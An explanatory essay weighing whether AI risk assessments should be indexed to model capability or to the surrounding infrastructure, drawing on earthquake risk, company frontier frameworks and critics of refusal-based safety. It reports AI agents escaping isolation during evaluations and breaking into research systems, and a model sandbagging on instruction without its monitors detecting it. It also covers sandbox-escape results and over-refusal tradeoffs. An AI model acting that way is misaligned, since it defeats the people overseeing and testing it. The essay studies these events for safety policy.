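# Should AI risk assessments be indexed to model capability or to the surrounding infrastructure?

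## What a risk assessment can be indexed to

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of how much harm an AI model could do and what precautions it needs. The model's developer usually makes it, sometimes with outside testers and sometimes because a law requires it. Nobody can examine every model with equal care, so companies and legislators use a measurable quantity, called the index of the assessment, to decide when an assessment is due and how strict the resulting safeguards must be. Most indexes in use today describe the model itself, either by the computing power used to train it or by its capability, meaning what tests show it can do with suitable tools and instructions. Critics argue that the same capability can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another, so the index should describe the setting, either alone or together with the model.

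### Two earthquakes of similar size

Seismologists have also had to choose an index for risk, and two earthquakes in 2010 showed the weakness of using magnitude. On 12 January, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti about 25 km from the capital, Port-au-Prince. *Overview of the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* (DesRoches, Comerio and colleagues, 2011) gives estimates of the dead ranging from 70,000 to 316,000; the higher figure is the Haitian government's. On 4 September, an earthquake of magnitude 7.1, or 7.2 on the scale that gives Haiti 7.0, struck the Canterbury region of New Zealand, 40 km west of Christchurch. It damaged the city badly, but *Magnitude 7.2*, an account by the national monitoring service GeoNet, lists no loss of life. Christchurch City Libraries count one death, from a heart attack that the earthquake may have caused.

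The buildings explain the gap much better than the strength of the shaking does. Jesse Dykstra, a natural hazards researcher writing in the NZ Herald, put the peak intensity at roughly IX to X on the Mercalli scale in both countries, though Christchurch was farther from the epicentre than Port-au-Prince. Haiti's building code was out of date, builders rarely used it and nobody enforced it. DesRoches and colleagues found that most well-built structures with an earthquake-resistant design stayed standing. New Zealand had been writing earthquake resistance into its building rules since the 1930s. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *The Darfield Earthquake* (2010) credits those rules and also luck, because the masonry fell into empty streets at 4:35 on a Saturday morning.

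At 12:51 pm on 22 February 2011, a shallow magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck close to the same city and killed 185 people, according to GeoNet's *Today marks the 10th anniversary of the 2011 Christchurch earthquake* (2021). It released less than a tenth of the energy of the September earthquake, so ranking the two by magnitude would put the less deadly one first.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

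Disaster researchers explain such cases by splitting risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, housing and other assets where the hazard can reach them. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the United Nations disaster agency's glossary, suggests measuring it by counting the people or the types of assets in an area. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets easier to harm. A violent earthquake under an empty desert is a large hazard with almost no exposure. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti was also a large hazard, but it reached some three million people in and around the capital, where vulnerable houses collapsed.

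In 2010 the United States Geological Survey (USGS) rebuilt its earthquake alerts on this logic. It had been sending them out on the basis of magnitude and location, or of how many people the shaking reached. The new system estimates deaths and economic losses, and the worse of the two sets the colour of the alert. USGS's *PAGER* (2010) gives the cut-offs: yellow from one death or $1 million in losses, orange from 100 deaths or $100 million, red from 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. In simplified form, the estimate of deaths is a sum over levels of shaking:

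deaths ≈ Σ N(s) × r(s)

Here N(s) is the number of people who feel shaking of intensity s, and r(s) is the share of them who would die, estimated from past earthquakes in the same country. The hazard determines where each intensity occurs, N is the exposure, and r is the vulnerability.

David Wald, one of the system's creators, explained the reason for the change in a USGS podcast. About 200 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 6, but only a dozen or two of them kill anyone or do significant damage. Alerts based on magnitude are therefore mostly for earthquakes that do little harm. From September 2010 to December 2025 the new system issued 10,513 alerts, of which 45 were red. USGS reports an accuracy of 95 per cent, but 96 per cent of the alerts were green, so a system that always showed green might have scored about as well. The new system is useful because it picks out the few dozen earthquakes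 that need an international response.

The calculation still begins with magnitude, but the better index also needs a population map, a loss model for each country and a long record of past disasters to fit the model to. USGS wanted to add detailed inventories of buildings and the movement of people over the day, but found such data slow to collect and missing for much of the world. Among other things, the first version did not account for the time of day, which spared Christchurch in the September earthquake but not in the February one.

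### Carrying the terms over to AI

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to events that AI causes or makes worse. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) breaks AI risk down further into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, which covers preventive measures.

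In the argument about indexes, capability corresponds to the hazard. Exposure and vulnerability lie in the surrounding infrastructure, which means everything outside the model that carries, amplifies, blocks or absorbs its effects. This infrastructure has four parts.

- Distribution channels are the routes by which an output reaches people or machines, such as print, broadcast, email, a social feed or a software interface.
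- Platform structure is the design of a channel: who may post, what the platform recommends, how easily users forward content, how the operator checks identity.
- Interconnection is the degree to which systems depend on or act on one another, so that a failure or an attack in one reaches others.
- Defences are the measures that stop harm on its way or limit it on arrival, from spam filters and software patches to vaccines.

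Channels and interconnection determine who or what an output can reach, so they count as exposure. Weak defences count as vulnerability. Platform structure counts as both, since a recommendation system widens exposure and a lax identity check makes people easier to fool.

The same model can be more or less dangerous depending on the infrastructure around it. A model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording is a serious danger if banks move money because they recognize a voice, and if one compromised account opens the way to several others. It is much less useful to a thief if every bank calls the customer back on a known number. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the priority is to limit the force it can apply. In a factory,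 the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a sure way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. Traditional safety engineering starts from such settings, but work on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) mostly treats risk as an aspect of capability and assesses it without a setting. McDermid and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a general-purpose model has no single setting to assess.

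Disaster planners work on exposure and vulnerability largely because they can't control earthquakes, whereas AI developers choose what to build, whether to release it and to whom. Because of this difference, the success of building codes is only weak evidence that AI policy should focus on infrastructure rather than the model.

Unlike earthquakes, attackers also adapt. An earthquake hits strong and weak buildings alike, so the average death rate from past earthquakes is a fair guide to the next one. A criminal with a voice-cloning model looks for a bank that doesn't call customers back to verify requests, so the weakest target within reach is a much better guide to the risk than average vulnerability. USGS could also fit its loss models to past earthquakes country by country, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models with new abilities.

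### The candidates

An index becomes a rule when someone attaches a value to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group reporting to the state's governor, defines a threshold as a decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. American law sets thresholds of $250 billion in assets for banks and 100 parts per million of lead, measured in a laboratory, for children's products. AI policy has six main candidates for the quantity to use, some in force and others only proposed.

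| Index | What it measures | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model | The developer, even before training; data-centre operators may be able to check |
| Tested capability | What the model achieves on tests, for instance of finding flaws in software | The developer, once the model exists; outsiders with access can repeat the tests |
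| Intended use | The job someone gives the model, such as screening job applicants | The business that deploys it; the original developer often cannot know |
| Developer's size | Revenue, staff or spending on research | The company, from its accounts; auditors can confirm |
| Reach | The number of people, businesses or systems that the model or platform serves | The company that hosts it, after release; for freely downloadable models, perhaps nobody |
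| State of the surrounding infrastructure | How far channels, platforms, connections and defences would spread or stop harm | No single party; platforms, network operators, banks and public agencies each see a piece |

Existing rules mix these measures. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, using compute as a proxy for capability. An annex to the Act lists other evidence for the European Commission to weigh, including the model's reach. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power and classifies developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue as "large". The leading companies' own safety frameworks rely on tested capability.

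Compute is a popular index because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only loosely linked to risk. The California report notes that compute does not account for how models are distributed and adopted, and recommends it at most as an easy first filter. Compute is also becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) cites o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations proposed that year in a Californian bill, SB 1047. The paper suggests indexing to the developer instead, by its yearly spending on AI research or on compute. The California report cautions against using company size as an index, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model while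 a large firm in another industry is only experimenting with AI. This is a good objection to counting staff or total revenue, but a weaker one to counting only spending on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, argue that an index should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible. The California report recommends matching the index to the purpose of the rule, so that a rule against misuse would use test results and a rule about large-scale disruption would use impact. It also recommends considering when the quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria conflict. Compute is available before training, test results only after training, and reach only after release, so the measures closest to actual harm tend to become available too late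 to change how the developer built the model.

The California report sorts possible thresholds into properties of the developer, the cost, the model and the impact. None of these categories covers the state of the surrounding infrastructure. Reach comes closest, but it measures only exposure, so ten thousand businesses with good defences count the same as ten thousand with none.

An assessment can also examine more than the measure it is indexed to. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to look at sources of risk beyond capability, such as a model's tendency to invent facts. A model's compute can therefore trigger an assessment that covers quite different things.

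### Where harm comes from, and what should trigger an assessment

People in this debate often claim both that the harm an AI model does depends mainly on the surrounding infrastructure and that the state of that infrastructure should determine when assessments happen and how strict they are. The second claim is prescriptive and doesn't follow from the first, descriptive one without further argument.

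The damage a tsunami does depends on the height of the wave at the shore, who is there and whether they can get away, but the first warning is normally based on seismic data alone. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Message Definitions* explains that this is to provide the earliest possible alert. NOAA's *Forecast & Warning* lists the inputs as the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude, and notes that messages often go out before any instrument has detected a wave. Forecasters know that magnitude is a poor guide to deaths, but they use it because it is available in time, and they upgrade or cancel the alert as better data come in.

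The factor that matters most may be outside any one actor's control. The developer of a voice-cloning model cannot make banks call customers back to verify requests, and no bank can make the others do so. An assessment indexed to bank security might describe the danger well but give the developer nothing it could act on. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated seven groups of actors separately on vulnerability and responsibility for each of 24 risks.

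The tsunami case does not rule out indexing risk assessments to infrastructure. The first tsunami warning has to go out before there is a wave at the shore, but bank procedures, unpatched software and hospital capacity exist before a developer releases a model, just as the weak houses of Port-au-Prince could be inspected the day before the earthquake of 12 January 2010. The prescriptive claim therefore depends on whether someone can measure those conditions well enough beforehand, and whether whoever receives the result has the power to act on it.

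## The case for indexing to model capability

The main practical argument for indexing risk assessments to capability is that developers can test a model before release and hold it back if they dislike the results, but nobody can test the world's banks, hospitals and computer networks in the same way. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first corporate policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

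### From threat model to release decision

The frameworks broadly follow the same steps, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in detail. The company starts with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI model to do serious harm and how. It tracks a capability closely only if the route to harm is plausible, tests can measure the capability, and the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be out of reach without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that meet these criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion does not meet them, and OpenAI thinks many of the problems it raises need solutions from society at large.

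For each area of risk, the company then describes a level of capability that would make the threat real. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI has two levels, High capability, which significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical capability, which creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

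Measuring how much a model helps someone requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has only the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon refers to a world with the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if a company compared each model only with the one before, ten small increases in capability could add up to a large danger without any of them crossing a threshold.

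OpenAI then tests what a determined attacker could get from the model, using the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. It starts with automated tests, each with a cut-off score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

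Some cut-offs have a firmer basis than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a test of how well a model finds errors in laboratory procedures. The cut-off is 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates, and Astra scored 48.4 per cent. Astra scored below the cut-offs for several newer tests of Critical capability in biology. OpenAI chose those cut-offs after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

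When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must guard against people misusing it, through refusals, monitoring and vetting of users. It must also limit what the model can reach and oversee what it does, in case the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Finally, it must protect the model from theft. OpenAI needs these safeguards in place before release at the High level, and during development too at the Critical level.

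OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends release, more tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Capability starts this process, but the group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose.

### The Astra decision

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

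A model can cross the capability threshold in either of two ways. It can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI began with public benchmarks, where a perfect score can mislead. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen many of the answers in training, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-day flaws.

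OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not contribute ideas, because the threshold concerns what a model can do alone. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

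Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran its own tests. The table combines some of its results with some of OpenAI's.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software of the kind OpenAI uses in its internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how programs function without their source code, in four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
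| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's experts had watched Astra defeat two hardened products. The published results leave some doubt about whether Astra can do this to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's findings.

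The safeguards covered both misuse and unwanted actions. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Other systems watch for the attempts that get through. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, with access for more defenders to follow. OpenAI also encrypted its stored copies of the model and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks,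 including some unrelated to security.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level. The framework contains no such specification. In a single post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. By then it had spent more than three weeks treating Astra as possibly Critical, and it had kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. The threshold changed what the company did, but outsiders had no prior standard for checking its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient.

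### What a developer can know and control

Model capability is easier to measure than the surrounding infrastructure because testers can study a model in a laboratory and repeat the experiment. OpenAI needed less than two days of machine time to learn that Astra could break into a current browser. Finding out how many computers run that browser, how quickly their owners install updates and what an intruder could reach from each one would take far longer, and the answer would be out of date by the time it was ready.

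Measured cyber capability, however, depends partly on the target. Astra's result depended on the quality of the browser, and if software makers fixed enough flaws in their products, the same model could no longer exploit "many hardened" systems. The developer avoids surveying all the world's software by picking a few well-defended products and assuming that most others are weaker.

Responsibility is also clearer when assessments are indexed to capability. OpenAI trained Astra, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and set the release date, so a regulator, a journalist or a court knows whom to ask. If hospitals are slow to install updates, many organisations share the job of fixing that, as they do with checks at banks. Even if the hospitals matter more, defenders of capability thresholds can argue that one company can act this month.

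A model's surroundings also change after it is assessed. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. A release that looks safe during the window could look reckless after it closes. Capability estimates also go out of date as users find better techniques, but for a model with fixed weights they mostly move upwards, and a developer can leave a margin for that. Defences can improve or decay, and the developer may not hear about either. OpenAI lists new features, new agents and unexpectedly capable updates among the events that call for a fresh assessment, but it does not list a decline in the world's defences.

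This weakens the argument from change somewhat. A threshold that ignores the surrounding infrastructure doesn't go out of date when that infrastructure changes, but only because it contains no information about it. If defences get worse, the danger rises whether or not anyone measures it. The better conclusion is that a developer should not use today's defences to justify a decision it can't reverse.

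### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is one such decision. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or let anyone download them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, argues that misuse of hosted models is relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse happens, and the company can then withdraw the model.

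Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. It cannot monitor a copy on someone else's hardware or close that person's account, and anyone with some skill can retrain the copy to stop refusing requests. A hosted model needs adequate defences around it until the next review, but a published one needs them for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A survey of present infrastructure cannot show that defences will remain adequate for that long. Before publication, though, a developer can estimate how much the model could do in the wrong hands, including after retraining. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for a new assessment when the company publishes weights, and for tests on a retrained version.

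Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, so developers pair almost every capability threshold with security against theft. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to keep out hackers working for states.

Irreversibility alone cannot serve as an index, because released weights cannot be recalled whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Only capability testing can distinguish the two in advance. This argument is weaker once another developer has published an equally capable model, because withholding a company's own weights then prevents much less harm. Similarly, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective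 than the rival.

### Capabilities beyond any defence

Some capabilities might be too dangerous for any realistic infrastructure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

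Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to release the same energy by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Cities could not have protected themselves with better walls or emergency services. A population of millions would include a few people who wanted to cause mass destruction, and they would be enough to cause it. The sensible time to intervene would be before the method became public.

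For AI, the argument supports raising an alarm when a model reaches a certain capability, whatever the state of the infrastructure. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology, which is close to Bostrom's case, covers a model that lets an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI estimates that such a pathogen could kill millions, "with few available societal safeguards".

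Those last words are a judgement about the surroundings, and so is Bostrom's hypothesis. He thinks a black ball would devastate civilisation in the "semi-anarchic default condition", where states have limited means of preventing crime, the world has limited means of solving global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Restricting technology is one of his remedies, but he doubts it can work as a general solution. His others include extremely effective policing and stronger global governance, which would both change the surroundings.

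The danger of knowledge about real nuclear weapons also depends on conditions outside the model. OpenAI has no threshold for these weapons and lists the subject for further research, giving as one reason that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment. That physical obstacle makes nuclear knowledge less dangerous. The companies therefore consider infrastructure, but mostly when they decide which thresholds to have. Bostrom's argument justifies leaving infrastructure out of the trigger only for capabilities that would overwhelm any defence likely to exist, and it gives no method for identifying those capabilities.

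### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's earlier policy tied thresholds to action more strictly than its current one does. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If a model reached the next threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, giving two main reasons.

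One problem with capability thresholds was that nobody could tell exactly when a model had crossed one. Anthropic found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, but this did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with their help. The company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reported a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

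Precaution works well when the safeguard is a better filter, but when it is a pause in development, a mistake is very expensive, and the company has a motive to find that its model falls just short of the threshold. Williams and Freund give this as a further reason for the rewrite, reporting that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that its models had reached higher thresholds because doing so would have triggered costly measures. Any index with severe consequences has this weakness when the company that bears them also does the measuring.

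The other main reason was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It calls this a collective action problem. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but the underlying point is sound. The danger to the public depends on every model in circulation, and a threshold in one company's policy controls only that company's models.

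The current version still has capability thresholds, but it lists two sets of safeguards for each. Anthropic plans to adopt the first set regardless of what its competitors do, and thinks the whole industry should adopt the second. Anthropic expects to meet both sets at the threshold for weapons that a novice could build with AI. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, and its own plan consists of security research, detailed logs of its internal AI development and published reports on risk.

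One threshold in the new policy depends on how AI is used as well as how capable it is. The column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the entry on sabotage covers AI with only a "moderate capacity" for independent action and deception if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore meet this threshold without becoming more capable, because an organisation gave it more access.

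Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with the research organisation GovAI but speak for themselves, at first disliked the rewrite. They worried most about the end of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They objected that security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves was now a recommendation rather than a commitment, and that the new reports would mostly leave Anthropic "grading its own homework".

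On closer reading they became more positive. The old policy had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and the authors had already thought a real pause unlikely. They prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. Existing protections stayed in place, and Anthropic must now publish a report on overall risk every three to six months. These reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. Since the authors made their assessment, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

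An honest policy is better than a fictitious one, but Anthropic's policy change removed much of what made the thresholds attractive. A capability index is useful because crossing a threshold leads to a known response. Anthropic still monitors the thresholds, but at the higher levels its response now depends partly on what its competitors do.

### What the frameworks leave out

Other companies' frameworks had gaps before Anthropic changed its own. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most of the twelve frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, named no capability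 at which the company would stop development, and included no systematic way of identifying unknown risks.

A company could fix the second of these gaps and keep its capability index, but the lack of a limit on risk is harder to fix. To show that expected deaths stay below some number, a company would have to estimate exposure (whom an attack would reach) and vulnerability (how well those people would cope). Tests of the model cannot measure either. Without those estimates, OpenAI could say that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but not how much risk remained.

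Tests can also understate a model's capability. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on an evaluation, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Nothing suggests that the model did this without being told to in the tests that mattered, and its high cybersecurity scores make it unlikely in that area. But a developer that relies on tested capability needs a reason beyond the test itself to trust a low score.

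In the summer of 2026, models below the Critical threshold caused serious security breaches. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

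Supporters of capability thresholds can fairly reply that a better estimate of capability would have led to better monitoring. But the agents did their damage before release, during tests meant to make release safe, and they could do it only because they were weakly isolated and had a route to the internet. In response, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training and monitoring. It also cut its riskier workloads off from the internet, removed shared services that an agent might exploit and reduced standing access rights. On 18 August it announced that it would revise its framework to take more account of what future models can do and of "the environments in which they operate".

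## The case for indexing to the surrounding infrastructure

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can judge a model's safety without first describing the environment it operates in. This was more than two years before OpenAI promised to take more account of its models' environments. Narayanan and Kapoor thought companies and governments focused too much on the model itself. Companies tested models for dangerous answers and trained them to refuse, while policymakers looked for a training compute threshold above which regulation should apply. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the popular figure of 10²⁶ operations fairly arbitrary.

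### The missing context

Their essay is mainly about misuse, and its argument has four steps.

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually has no information about that, and an attacker can keep it out of the request.
3. The model therefore cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so training it to refuse will either block too many legitimate users or let too many attackers through.
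4. The main defences against misuse therefore belong at the places where attackers use the outputs, which Narayanan and Kapoor call attack surfaces.

Phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment, fit this argument best. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive ones, using public information to tailor them to a particular person. But the text of such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The malicious part is the file, which the model never handles. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write honest ones, including marketing. The recipient's mail system, however, can scan the attachment and check the link against a list of known bad addresses.

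They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Information about creating pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard parts come later: getting the raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model could help with those steps too, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so it would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist. Suppliers of biological materials can provide a downstream defence by checking orders and the people placing them. This defence has less room for error than a mail filter, which can let some bad messages through and be updated to catch similar ones.

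Their last example is propaganda. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. Here the platform has little more information than the model, since the post is true wherever anyone reads it. The platform can detect a network of fake accounts spreading the post, which is the kind of defence they suggest, but a misleading post from an honest-looking account would get past both the model and the platform.

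All the examples support step 3, but step 4 also requires somebody downstream to know more than the model does. This is clearly true for phishing, partly true for pathogens and doubtful for misleading posts.

### What a refusal costs

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and they want developers to train models to refuse to make it. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They corrected the essay and added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

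This correction matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. The model is as ignorant about consent as it is about phishing, yet refusing makes sense in one case and not in the other. Ignorance alone therefore does not decide whether a safeguard belongs in the model. The cost of its mistakes does, and a simple inequality shows how. Refusing every request of a certain kind is worthwhile if

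p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the share of those requests that come from people who mean harm, H is the expected harm that refusing one of them prevents, and B is the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. If one request for an email in 10,000 came from a fraudster, refusing them all would pay only if each refused fraudster would have done about 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. Few phishing emails meet that standard, especially since a fraudster can write one unaided. A request that could lead to a pandemic is different, because H might be so large that refusal pays even when only one person in a million asking has bad intentions.

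H counts only the harm that a refusal prevents. If the same answer is in any university library, H is close to zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe this is true of much of the information on pathogens. Their disagreement with the companies over biology is therefore mostly about factual questions of how much a model adds and how hard the later steps are. Missing context is a strong objection to refusing everyday tasks that are occasionally used for crime, but a much weaker objection to refusals meant to prevent the rare, catastrophic misuse that capability thresholds are meant to catch.

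### Marginal risk and early warning

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend moving the main defences outside the model and assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. This assessment also accounts for existing defences. They had worked with a large group of researchers on a framework for assessing marginal risk and applied it to openly available models. They found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

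The finding on software flaws described the models of early 2024, and an openly available model with Astra's abilities would surely lead to a different finding. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which is why some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds use a fixed year for comparison.

Even with a good baseline, marginal risk is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model than to an organization defending itself against misuse. Suppose ten available models can each help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. An eleventh adds little risk, so its developer has little reason to withhold it. But the hospital faces the danger from all eleven and should prepare for that.

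Narayanan and Kapoor also want to change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They think testers should build the best attack tools they can, use them to find out what attackers have newly become able to do, and warn defenders early. An example is automating a whole cyberattack, from gathering personal details to covering the tracks. They see no point in asking whether anyone could misuse a model, because someone always could.

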